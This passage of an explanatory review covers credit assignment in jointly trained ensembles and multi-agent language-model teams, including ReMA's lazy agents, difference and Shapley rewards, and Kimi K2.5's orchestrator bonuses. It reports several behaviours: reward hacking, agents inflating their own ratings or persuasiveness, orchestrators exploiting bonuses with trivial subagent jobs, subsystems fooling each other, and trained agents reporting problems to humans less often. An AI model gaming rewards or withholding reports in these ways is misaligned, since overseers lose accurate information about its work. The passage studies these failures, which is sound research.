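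Another objection is that joint training does not reward inflating diversity. If two members move apart without changing the joint loss, the average member loss must have risen by exactly as much as diversity did, so the ensemble gains nothing.

The algebra is right, and it counts against the idea that joint training rewards diversity for its own sake. It doesn't rule out collusion, though, because training can drift to a solution that is merely no worse than the alternatives. The brain-decoding experiment also differs from an ensemble because every recording goes through the same weights. The recordings are interchangeable, so the network can't give one of them a lasting offset of +5 and another −5. In the terms used for robot teams, the members are clones. The experiment shows that a joint loss can work well, but it is weaker evidence about separate networks that can diverge.

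### Members that stop learning

A different failure appears in Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*. They trained ensembles of eight adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to one frozen language model, to answer multiple-choice questions. The joint loss depends on the average probability that the members give to the correct answer. Its gradient weights each member's update on a question by the member's "responsibility" for that question:

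responsibility = member's probability for the correct answer / sum of all members' probabilities for it

If one of two members gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and the other gives it 1%, the weaker member's responsibility is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. The weaker member therefore receives almost no training signal, even though it has more to learn. Lin and colleagues call this responsibility starvation.

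Collusion should leave the training loss low but hurt performance on new data, whereas starvation raises the training loss itself. With Qwen3-4B as the language model, joint training ended with a joint loss of 0.261 on its training questions, while independent training reached 0.004 without ever targeting the joint loss. With Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight jointly trained members each gave the same answer to every question in one benchmark, and all eight had a worse log loss than uniform guessing.

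The remedy is to mix in a little of the members' individual loss. Giving it a weight of 10% raises the weaker member's share of the training signal in the example from 1% to about 6%. Qwen3-4B's joint training loss fell to 0.020. On new questions, Llama 3.2-3B's joint loss fell from 0.610 to 0.427, and the best setting for each of the four language models included some individual loss. Doubling the ensemble to 16 members made pure joint training much worse (0.960) but slightly improved the mixture (0.390). Lin and colleagues trained each setting only once, so small differences may be chance, but these are large.

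The right weight depends on how competent the members are to begin with. With a weight of only 1%, Qwen3-4B came within one percentage point of the accuracy of independent training. Llama 3.2-1B, the weakest of the four models, needed fully independent training.

This mixture is the same objective that Jeffares and colleagues used to study collusion. They noticed that collusion mostly appeared near fully joint training, and suggested that partial joint training might be worth pursuing. Other recent work changes the training procedure or the loss instead. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains the members of language-model ensembles one after another, citing the risk that joint optimisation collapses. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) trains decoders, which correct errors in transmitted data, using a loss based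 on the best member. This produced fewer errors than the other learned methods in the comparison. A plausible reason is that members can't rely on their mistakes cancelling out when only the best member counts.

### Why this isn't defection

The members of a jointly trained ensemble have no individual scores, so the learner at +5 gains nothing at the expense of the one at −5. Neither is free riding, since each corrects the other's error. The problem is that the joint score treats all ensembles whose predictions have the right average as equally good, including ones that become inaccurate on new data or when a member is missing.

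Jointly trained learners drift in ways that don't affect the group's training loss but leave each learner useless by itself. By contrast, the agents that Takata and colleagues evolved alone apparently drifted in ways that mattered only when they were in a group.

Starvation is a little closer to competition. The responsibilities for a question add up to 1, so a member that already does well takes up training signal that a weaker one needs. Even so, each update is computed to lower the joint loss, and a member is never rewarded for holding another back. The remedy is also different. If members were defecting, a developer would put less weight on individual scores, but adding some individual score helps with starvation.

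### Subagents inside one network

An ensemble's members are easy to identify because a developer put them there. A single network might also develop parts that behave like agents with different goals. In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant describe the general problem of building an agent whose parts don't work at cross purposes. Someone building a house might delegate the stairs, but a subagent that cares only about stairs could spoil the house. Giving it the whole goal would defeat the purpose of delegating, which is to hand it a smaller problem. The subagent therefore works towards a substitute goal, which it can achieve without serving the original one.

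Their example of open conflict is an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, fooling the first may become easier than doing well. They conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being equally powerful. They also mention pairs of networks that train against each other, where training can fail because one becomes so strong that the other no longer gets a useful signal. Lin and colleagues later measured a similar kind of starvation.

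Demski and Garrabrant think subsystems that people design explicitly may be manageable, but they worry more about search. Training searches a vast range of possible networks for one that does well, and the network it finds may contain a part that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective only has to be useful on the training data, so it can differ from the one the developer intended.

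All of this is argument, and several readers questioned how far it applies. In the comments, Rohin Shah pointed out that a subgoal can come with limits on time and on the actions allowed. For example, he aims to write good posts but doesn't polish them forever. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that engineers already handle mismatched goals in ordinary components by restricting what the components can output. Even a very capable component can do only limited harm if all it can do is choose which items to show a user. Garrabrant himself called it "pretty unrealistic" that the belief-forming part would seize control to make the world more predictable. He expected a system to go wrong in some less tidy way first.

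### Does a single gradient prevent conflict?

There is a simple argument that parts of one network can't compete during training. Divide the network's weights into two parts, a and b, and let L(a, b) be the loss. A training step of size η changes each part in proportion to its own gradient:

Δa = −η ∂L/∂a and Δb = −η ∂L/∂b

For a small enough step, the loss then changes by approximately

ΔL = −η (|∂L/∂a|² + |∂L/∂b|²)

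Neither term in the brackets can be negative, so neither part's update raises the loss. If a group of weights began to increase its own influence on the output in a way that made the output worse, the next update would weaken it. The two parts have an extreme form of shared fate. Neither has a separate measure of success, so neither can be strengthened for doing well at the other's expense.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion covers only the loss on the training data. A part that helps there may do harm elsewhere, which is what worries Demski and Garrabrant. The conclusion also doesn't limit how the parts can change where the loss is flat, as in collusion, or guarantee that every part keeps learning, as in starvation. There is experimental evidence for both failures in ensembles, but it is unknown whether anything similar happens between goal-directed parts of a single network.

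*Selection processes for subagents* suggests five ways in which training could nevertheless produce several agent-like parts:

- An animal that must fight or flee before it knows how strong a predator is might prepare both plans in parallel, so a network under time pressure might develop two planners.
- Several small circuits, each handling one goal, may be easier for training to find than one large circuit that handles them all.
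- A network that has to predict many agents might simulate them internally, and the simulations could come to influence its own decisions.
- If the goals used in training change from time to time, separate parts might specialise in each.
- Parts that criticise or oppose each other might improve performance, as debate does among people.

The essay describes these as rough thoughts, and it proposes experiments but reports none. In one proposed experiment, a network would learn a game in which the fact that determines the best move reaches only the last layer. Finding duplicate planning circuits in the earlier layers would support the first idea.

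Most of these proposals are compatible with the single-gradient argument. They explain why a network might contain several agents, but each agent survives because it lowers the shared loss. Changing goals are a more serious exception. If a network trains on finding food one week and on hiding from predators the next, the loss is no longer fixed, and the first week's updates can strengthen the food-finding part even if this makes the network worse at hiding.

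Evolutionary biology suggests another possible gap. In a population of size N, chance outweighs fitness differences much smaller than about 1/N, so slightly harmful variants can persist. Training is also noisy, because it estimates the gradient from small random batches of data. A part of a network that did very little harm might escape correction in the same way. But a selfish gene spreads by leaving extra copies of itself, and a harmful part trained under a single loss has no such advantage, so noise might let it persist but wouldn't by itself make it grow. Nobody appears to have tested this analogy on goal-directed parts of a network.

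### A theory of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which works on the mathematics of systems composed of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with Anthropic's Claude, Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as companies made up of departments or states made up of citizens. He treats a collective as an agent when attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour, which is true of many companies but not of a crowd in a shopping centre.

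Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents in it. It should also describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts, and represent beliefs and goals. The Price equation meets the first requirement, since one can apply it again inside each group, and it describes one kind of conflict between levels. But it does not represent what the parts believe or want.

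He compares the situation to the study of cooperation and conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood parts of the subject but nobody had made it mathematical. For AI, he imagines a model in which one part tracks helpfulness and another harmlessness, and asks how the whole should change as they interact. He also imagines such a model preparing data for its own further training. That would weaken the single-gradient argument considerably, because a part that helped choose the data could affect which parts the next round strengthened.

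Kulveit offers an analogy and a research proposal, but no theory to test yet. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists his essay in a research area with only an estimated five to ten full-time researchers.

One reader asked if the key question was just whether the top-level agent is aligned. Kulveit replied that the top level needn't be the most powerful. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is an agent made of students, but it is weak compared with its members. The reader also doubted that minds or the first human-level AI systems would be well described as collections of agents, expecting their components to be less agent-like.

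The second doubt is reasonable, and the evidence from ensembles doesn't settle it, because their members are predictors with no evident goals. But the ensembles are evidence against examining only the top level of a system. In the regression experiments, a colluding ensemble could predict well as long as all its members were present. Its weakness appeared when the researchers examined the members' offsets or removed some members.

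## Language-model teams that share one reward

The members of an ensemble can learn from a gradient that runs through their averaged prediction. Language-model agents pass text to each other, and a gradient can't run back through words that an agent has already picked, so developers usually train such teams by reinforcement learning. In the simplest scheme, every agent receives the team's score, G, as its reward:

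change to agent i's weights ∝ G × (direction that makes agent i's output more probable)

On average, over many attempts, these changes raise the team's score. But Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) explain in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that each change is noisy because an agent's update also reflects chance variation in what every other agent does.

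Suppose three agents answer a question independently, and the team earns 1 if at least one of them is right. If A and B are right and C is wrong, all three receive 1, so training reinforces C's mistake. C's right answers still earn slightly more on average than its wrong ones, because A and B are sometimes both wrong. If A and B are each right 80% of the time, the team succeeds on every attempt when C is right and on 96% of attempts when C is wrong, so C has to learn from a difference of four percentage points.

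### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described the classic remedy, the difference reward, in 2001. This kind of score, which also helped to select rescue boats, gives each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. In the example, the team would still have earned 1 without A, because B was also right, so A's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. B's is zero for the same reason, and C's is zero because a wrong answer adds nothing, so no agent gets credit for the team's success.

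This is accurate because neither answer made a difference on that attempt, although it may look unfair to A and B. A earns 1 whenever it is the only agent with the right answer. If A became less reliable, B would more often be the only agent with the right answer and would start to earn credit.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting any amount from an agent's reward leaves its average update unchanged, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the agent's own output. A difference reward therefore pushes each agent in the same average direction as the shared reward and can help only by reducing noise. They compared the two rewards on school maths problems, with a router choosing which agent's answer the team submitted. With nine agents, the difference reward led to faster learning and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no clear difference.

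### Lazy agents in ReMA

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a shared reward in ReMA, a framework in which two agents take turns solving maths problems. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and comments on progress, and a reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. Both agents use the same model weights, with different instructions. The reward depends only on the final answer, and every turn receives the same reward.

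After training, the reasoning agent often did almost nothing. In one example, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planning agent did the whole calculation but overlooked that E appears twice, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank. The planning agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent submitted the wrong answer.

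The researchers measured this laziness by blocking the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn, then comparing the model's word probabilities for the next turn with and without the block. If the probabilities barely change, the blocked turn had little influence. The measure doesn't show whether the influence was good, since a confidently stated mistake can also change what comes next.

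In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Instructing the reasoning agent not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, and the researchers' own training method raised it to 78.4%.

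The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems, so it is weak evidence that training did harm. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. But the same model trained to work alone averaged 55.1%, so the second agent made the system worse. With the researchers' method, the two-agent team averaged 58.4%.

### Dividing by the number of turns

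Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training formula. ReMA uses a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. An attempt that scores above the average has a positive "advantage", and training reinforces it. ReMA also divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the exchange, T, so that long exchanges don't dominate training.

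Their theorem compares a short and a long exchange that begin identically and earn the same reward. If Z is a turn's update before the division, then

size of short update / size of long update = (T_long / T_short) / κ, where κ = |Z_long| / |Z_short|

The short exchange gets the larger update unless the long one's Z is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths. Suppose a blank reply leads to a correct answer in two turns, and a real calculation leads to a correct answer in four turns. If κ is 1, training reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly as the calculation.

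The researchers add that the bias also holds for wrong answers because training penalises the short exchange less, but their formula implies the opposite. The short exchange gets the larger update whether the answer is right or wrong, so when the answer is wrong, training discourages a blank reply twice as strongly as a real calculation. If blank replies and real calculations succeed equally often, GRPO's positive and negative advantages cancel out for each, and dividing by T favours neither. Dividing by T favours blank replies only if they succeed more often than average, and training would then favour them even without the division, though less strongly.

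The theorem shows how the formula could amplify laziness, but not why laziness starts. One possible reason is that long exchanges give the model more chances to get confused. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models do worse when they receive a task over several turns. They also found that lazy exchanges were shorter during the first 20 training steps. The theorem depends on this difference in length, but the difference doesn't show that the division caused the lazy exchanges.

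### Three changes and their effects

The researchers' method removes the division by T and adds two rewards. An agent receives one of them for influencing the next turn. A single exchange gives a rough estimate of influence, so the method averages the estimates over turns that express nearly the same idea in different attempts.

The other reward applies to restarts, in which the reasoning agent discards its earlier replies and begins again. The reward is positive if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and negative if hiding them has the opposite effect.

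To see what each change contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained versions that lacked one of them:

| Version (7-billion-parameter model) | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| All three changes | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Division by T kept | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| No influence reward | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
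| No restart reward | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

The AIME differences amount to one or two problems, but the pattern is similar on all four benchmarks. Dropping the influence reward lowered accuracy at least as much as keeping the division did, so the division is probably not the whole explanation. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how lazy the agents were in each version.

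The researchers also tried using a second model to score every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. However, the formula they give adds the turn's score to a term that tracks how much the model has changed since it produced the attempt, rather than to the reward. The experiment is therefore a poor test of scoring individual turns.

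### Same weights and same reward

ReMA's agents are clones (their relatedness is 1), like the robots in the best cooperative teams, so training can't favour a lazy agent's weights over its partner's. The reasoning agent contributes little to the joint reward, which fits the definition of free riding, but it has no score of its own and so gains nothing over the planning agent. Its laziness therefore can't be selfishness that selection favoured within the team, and must come from what the loss function reinforces in the exchange as a whole. A planning agent that can already solve most problems may have little use for a partner with identical abilities.

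Much larger teams have learned to work together under the same arrangement. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Every word any of them writes receives the same training signal. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

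A likely reason Avalon's results differ from ReMA's is that Avalon's teams work against a deadline, so they can earn more by working in parallel. ReMA's agents take turns, so a second agent saves no time. Even for Avalon, much of the gain comes from extra computation. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain.

Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool. A genome seems a closer comparison, because a gene pool contains competing variants, whereas these agents have identical weights and specialise according to their instructions and experience, much as the cells of a body do.

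The agents succeeded at the team's task and almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training never rewarded such reports, though they haven't tested the explanation.

The exact form of the team reward also affects what agents learn. *s³* (2026) pays a team only if at least one agent reaches the correct answer:

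R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes. A team that succeeds using half its allowance receives a reward of 0.875. Failing teams lose nothing for the tokens they use, because a deduction would reward them for giving up early. According to *s³*, using the average of the agents' scores as the reward would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer. Under the *s³* reward, an agent helps its team by staying silent when it has nothing to add.

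### Teams with separate weights

When agents have separate weights, each can change without the others. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate weights directly, and found a problem with using one average reward for agents that are active on different occasions.

Suppose a team attempts a question ten times and succeeds eight times, so its average reward is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. It calls a search agent twice in each failed attempt and once in a single successful one. Plain GRPO subtracts 0.8 from each reward and divides by 0.4, which gives the search agent four advantages of −2 and one of +0.5. Feng and colleagues show that the typical squared size of an agent's update grows with the factor

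(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the team's average reward and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities over the turns when agent k is active. Here μₖ is 0.2 and σₖ is 0.4, so the factor is 3.25. Their remedy is to normalise each agent's rewards by its own average and standard deviation. The search agent's advantages become −0.5 for each failure and +2 for the success, and the factor falls to 1.

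The tests on maths problems used a solver and a verifier, while those on factual questions used a verifier, a search agent and an answering agent. The figures are average accuracies.

| Task and model | Shared weights, plain GRPO | Shared weights, per-agent | Separate weights, plain GRPO | Separate weights, per-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
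| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

Per-agent normalisation helped in every case, and neither shared nor separate weights were consistently better. The one severe failure was plain GRPO with separate weights on the larger search model, where the team learned to stop calling the search agent altogether. The verifier earned the same reward as the agent it had stopped calling, so it gained nothing at that agent's expense, and this wasn't defection either. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to excessively large updates.

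A shared reward gives no agent an advantage over its teammates, whether or not they share weights. But a team with no conflict of interest can still learn badly, as the mixed robot teams that pushed only large tokens did. Moonshot AI avoided some of these learning problems in Kimi K2.5 by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator.

### Working out who contributed

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit among agents whose contributions overlap. Each agent's credit is the amount it adds to the team's score when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. In the example with three agents, whichever of A and B joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2 and C gets 0. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive: agents that contribute equally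 get equal credit, agents that contribute nothing get none, and the credits add up to the team's score.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore approximates each subagent's Shapley value with a difference reward, which measures how much the full team's score drops when that subagent is removed. It adds this to a shared reward and a reward for using tools correctly. The team's planner and subagents share weights. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the subagents only and 50.8% with both.

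Training with this credit reduced the share of subagent calls that made the result worse from 5.5% to 4.4% and raised the share that improved it from 11.0% to 13.0%. The remaining calls, about 83%, made no difference, like A's and B's answers in the example, so their difference reward is zero.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a difference reward to a "thinker" that writes out its reasoning and a "solver" that gives the final answer. They rewarded the thinker according to how much better the solver did with its help than alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points in four models, but results on other benchmarks were mixed. When the thinker and solver were different models, MATH500 accuracy was 87.0% with the difference reward and 87.2% with the shared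 one. The method also used extra computation to run the solver alone, so the gains don't come from a like-for-like comparison.

Another drawback of removing an agent is that the agents after it have to work with an empty message, which they might never see in normal use. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one message with another that the same agent might have written, then lets the rest of the team finish the task. If one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four runs and an alternative does so in one of four, the first plan's advantage is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

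This message-level method reached 82.8% on MATH500 with a team of two agents, compared with 74.5% when every message got the same team score and 69.3% when a separate model predicted each message's value. These are averages over five training runs that limited the agents to short replies. The advantage was smaller with longer replies. Over four benchmarks, the method improved on the starting model by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for training with predicted values.

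The method becomes less informative in long chains. Chen and colleagues split their data in half and checked whether both halves ranked alternative opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the opening message hardly affected the result. The method also requires a record of everything that later agents read, which is hard to obtain if they act on a changing outside world. The method was still unusual in May 2026. Among 84 works in a curated collection, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) found only one method that explicitly estimated such credit for single messages.

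Wolpert and Tumer also proposed comparing an agent's action with the average of what it might have done, which they called the aristocrat utility. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extended this to language-model agents that act in a fixed order. It measured regret, the reward lost during training by not acting as well as possible. The method's regret was 17% lower than that of the best similar rival on science questions, and 61% lower than that of a version of GRPO for teams on programming tasks.

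### When individual pay brings defection back

Rewarding agents individually is safe if an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. Shared weights don't guarantee this. Suppose two copies of a model can each take an action that adds 1 to its own reward and subtracts 3 from the other's. The action benefits the copy that takes it whatever the other does, so individual rewards reinforce it, and both copies end up with −2. Evolution would eliminate this behavior because it compares whole models, and a model that takes the action would score −2 alongside its copy, while one that doesn't would score 0. Gradient training instead credits each action with its effect on the reward of the agent that took it. Cloning, which protects robots under individual selection, therefore wouldn't protect language-model agents trained this way.

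Rewarding only the agent whose answer the team uses creates a similar conflict. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time, agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and a router picks each equally often. Agent 1's average reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the team scores 0.75. If agent 1 becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, and the router then picks it 80% of the time, its average reward rises to 0.48 but the team's score falls to 0.66. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the error in this kind of training equals the reward an agent takes from its competitors. The error disappears if the router ignores what the agents write, but then it can't pick the better answer.

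A true Shapley value can also reward defection, because it counts how well an agent would do in smaller teams. With two agents, agent 1's value is half of what it scores alone plus half of what it adds to agent 2's score. Suppose agent 2 scores 0.3 alone, and agent 1 changes its plans so that its score alone rises from 0.2 to 0.7 while the pair's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Agent 1's Shapley value rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but its difference reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A planner rewarded by Shapley value could therefore get a higher reward by doing the whole job itself, even if its partner would have done part of it better.

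Difference rewards lose their protection if the score "without" an agent still reflects what that agent did, as happened with the boat that blocked another. The method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* has the same weakness, because it removes a subagent's work from the record but leaves the other agents' work unchanged. Li and colleagues avoid this by having the solver start again from the original question.

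Other schemes use language models to judge how much credit each agent deserves. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a scheme in which a separate model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent's contribution, so an agent could gain by sounding useful. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the thinker and solver rate themselves and each other. When the answer is right, the agent with the higher combined rating gets a larger bonus, so each can gain by overrating itself and underrating its partner. When the answer is wrong, a high rating brings more blame, and the adjustment is always small compared with the reward for the answer. Both features weaken the incentive to distort the ratings, but an agent that can tell when the team's answer is right could still exploit them.

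Rewarding agents individually can also fail because it leaves out a helper. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports on a cooperative task in which one agent supplies another, the chef. The two learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for the chef's work, but when only the chef received it, the average return was about 65 points lower, at 0.4.

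## Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator trained over frozen subagents

Moonshot AI released Agent Swarm with its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Agent Swarm avoids part of the credit problem by training only one agent, the orchestrator, which divides a task, creates subagents, assigns each a part and combines their results. The subagents run on checkpoints, copies of the model saved earlier in its training, and their weights never change.

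The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes two tools that the orchestrator uses to manage its subagents. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt (standing instructions that define its role), and the other assigns it a task. The subagent then searches the web or runs code on its own and sends back a single message. In one demonstration, the orchestrator received 32 video game recordings totaling 24 hours, gave each to a separate subagent, and built a web page from their findings. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator can use up to 100 subagents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls in total.

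### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

One of Moonshot's two reasons for freezing the subagents was that the final answer doesn't show which of them did their parts well. Suppose ten subagents each independently get their part right 95% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all ten parts are. The team then fails in 40% of attempts. In an average failed attempt, nearly nine of the ten subagents got their parts right, but a shared penalty would discourage what all ten did. Moonshot left the subagents' actions out of the training objective. The orchestrator's training treats a subagent's reply as an observation, much like the contents of a web page.

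Freezing the subagents keeps their error rates constant, so bad luck averages out over many attempts and a better way of dividing the task still earns more reward on average. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* overstates this when it claims that, with frozen subagents, all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's decisions. In the example, an orchestrator that divided every task perfectly would still fail 40% of the time.

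The other reason for freezing the subagents was training instability. If the subagents were learning too, an instruction that worked well at one point in training might work badly later, and the orchestrator would have to keep relearning how to manage them. Moonshot did change the subagents during training, starting with small models for efficiency and later moving to larger ones, but it kept each model's weights fixed.

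### Two temporary bonuses

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × creation bonus + λ₂ × completion bonus

The task result measures how good the final answer is. The creation bonus rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the completion bonus rewards it according to the share of subtasks they finish. Moonshot reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the task result counts by the end.

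The creation bonus is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. An orchestrator that hasn't learned to delegate will probably do it badly, and training only on results may then push it back to working alone before it improves. But rewarding the creation of subagents invites "spurious parallelism", where the orchestrator creates many of them without dividing the task usefully. The completion bonus is meant to prevent this.

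Suppose, for example, that the orchestrator solves 60% of tasks alone but only 50% when it first tries to divide them, and that each bonus is worth up to 0.2.

| What the orchestrator does | Average task result | With creation bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task clumsily; subagents finish 90% of their jobs | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Works alone, but also creates subagents with impossible jobs | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
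| Works alone, but also creates subagents with trivial jobs | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the creation bonus, the orchestrator earns more reward for dividing a task clumsily than for working alone, but it earns the most for giving subagents impossible jobs. The completion bonus fixes this, but the orchestrator can still exploit it by assigning trivial jobs, which subagents always finish. How serious this loophole is depends on what counts as a finished subtask, which Moonshot's description of the reward doesn't specify.

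Phasing out the bonuses removes the gain from trivial jobs. If practice has by then raised the success rate of real division to, say, 75%, the orchestrator will keep dividing tasks because that now gets better results. If the rate is still below 60% when the bonuses disappear, serial collapse is likely to return. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the schedule, but Moonshot's account of the swarm omits both this and the starting weights.

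Clumsy division meets the definition of defection because it raises the orchestrator's own score while lowering the whole system's success rate from 60% to 50%. Moonshot deliberately accepts some defection early on so that the orchestrator gets practice.

The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Many required searching a large number of independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, which a single agent could hardly finish within its limits. The orchestrator's prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

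### Critical steps

Moonshot limits the orchestrator by time rather than by total work. It divides an attempt into stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents, and counts

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator spends one step starting ten subagents and each takes 20 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps, although the subagents take 200 steps in total. If one of them takes 60 steps, the count rises to 61, however quickly the other nine finish. The orchestrator could bring it back to 21 by splitting the slow job into three equal parts that run in parallel.

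According to *Kimi K2.5*, creating too many subtasks brings "little benefit" under this measure. But the measure also does little to penalize it. An eleventh subagent that spent 20 steps repeating another's work would leave the total at 21, so if an orchestrator learned to create unnecessary subagents while the bonuses lasted, training on this measure would do little to reverse that. Moonshot's reinforcement learning does reward using fewer tokens, which may discourage such waste if the reward applied to the swarm.

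### How much the swarm helps

WideSearch is a benchmark in which an agent collects facts from the web and enters them in a table. Moonshot scores it by item-level F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. The swarm raised this score from 72.8% to 79.0%. It was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent at reaching a given score between 30% and 70%, and saved the most time at the highest scores.

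The gain looks larger on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, where a single agent scored 60.6% and the swarm 78.4%. But much of this gain seems to come from handling long tasks better. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and the single agent failed any question on which it ran out of context. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history once it reached a threshold, it scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's advantage from 17.8 points to 3.5.

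The swarm also does more work than a single agent. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps, and Moonshot AI says on a customer help page that a swarm task uses several times as much credit as an ordinary agent task. Moonshot's results don't include a single agent with the same total computation or a swarm whose orchestrator lacked the special training, so they can't show how much the training contributed. The help page also lists BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. These are far below the scores in the technical report, and Moonshot doesn't explain the difference there.

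Kimi K2.5 looks less impressive in an outside test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which had ten models act as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Kimi kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Kimi's average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for the best open model. It did better on tasks that depended on choosing suitable subagents, leading the open models on two of the three.

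Kimi ran many subagents for a modest saving, as one would expect if it had kept a habit of creating them after the creation bonus ended. This isn't strong evidence of such a habit, because Qwen3.5 also ran unusually many. The test also differed from Kimi's training. Gao and colleagues hid part of the task from the orchestrators, barred them from using tools themselves, and supplied subagents from a shared pool of models that included GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. An orchestrator that has learned to manage frozen copies of its own earlier versions may manage unfamiliar models less well.

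### Training both levels together

Frozen subagents can't improve at their part of the job. A subagent that tends to leave out its sources will keep doing so, and the orchestrator can only learn to work around it, perhaps by asking for sources every time. Training the subagent as well could teach it to include them.

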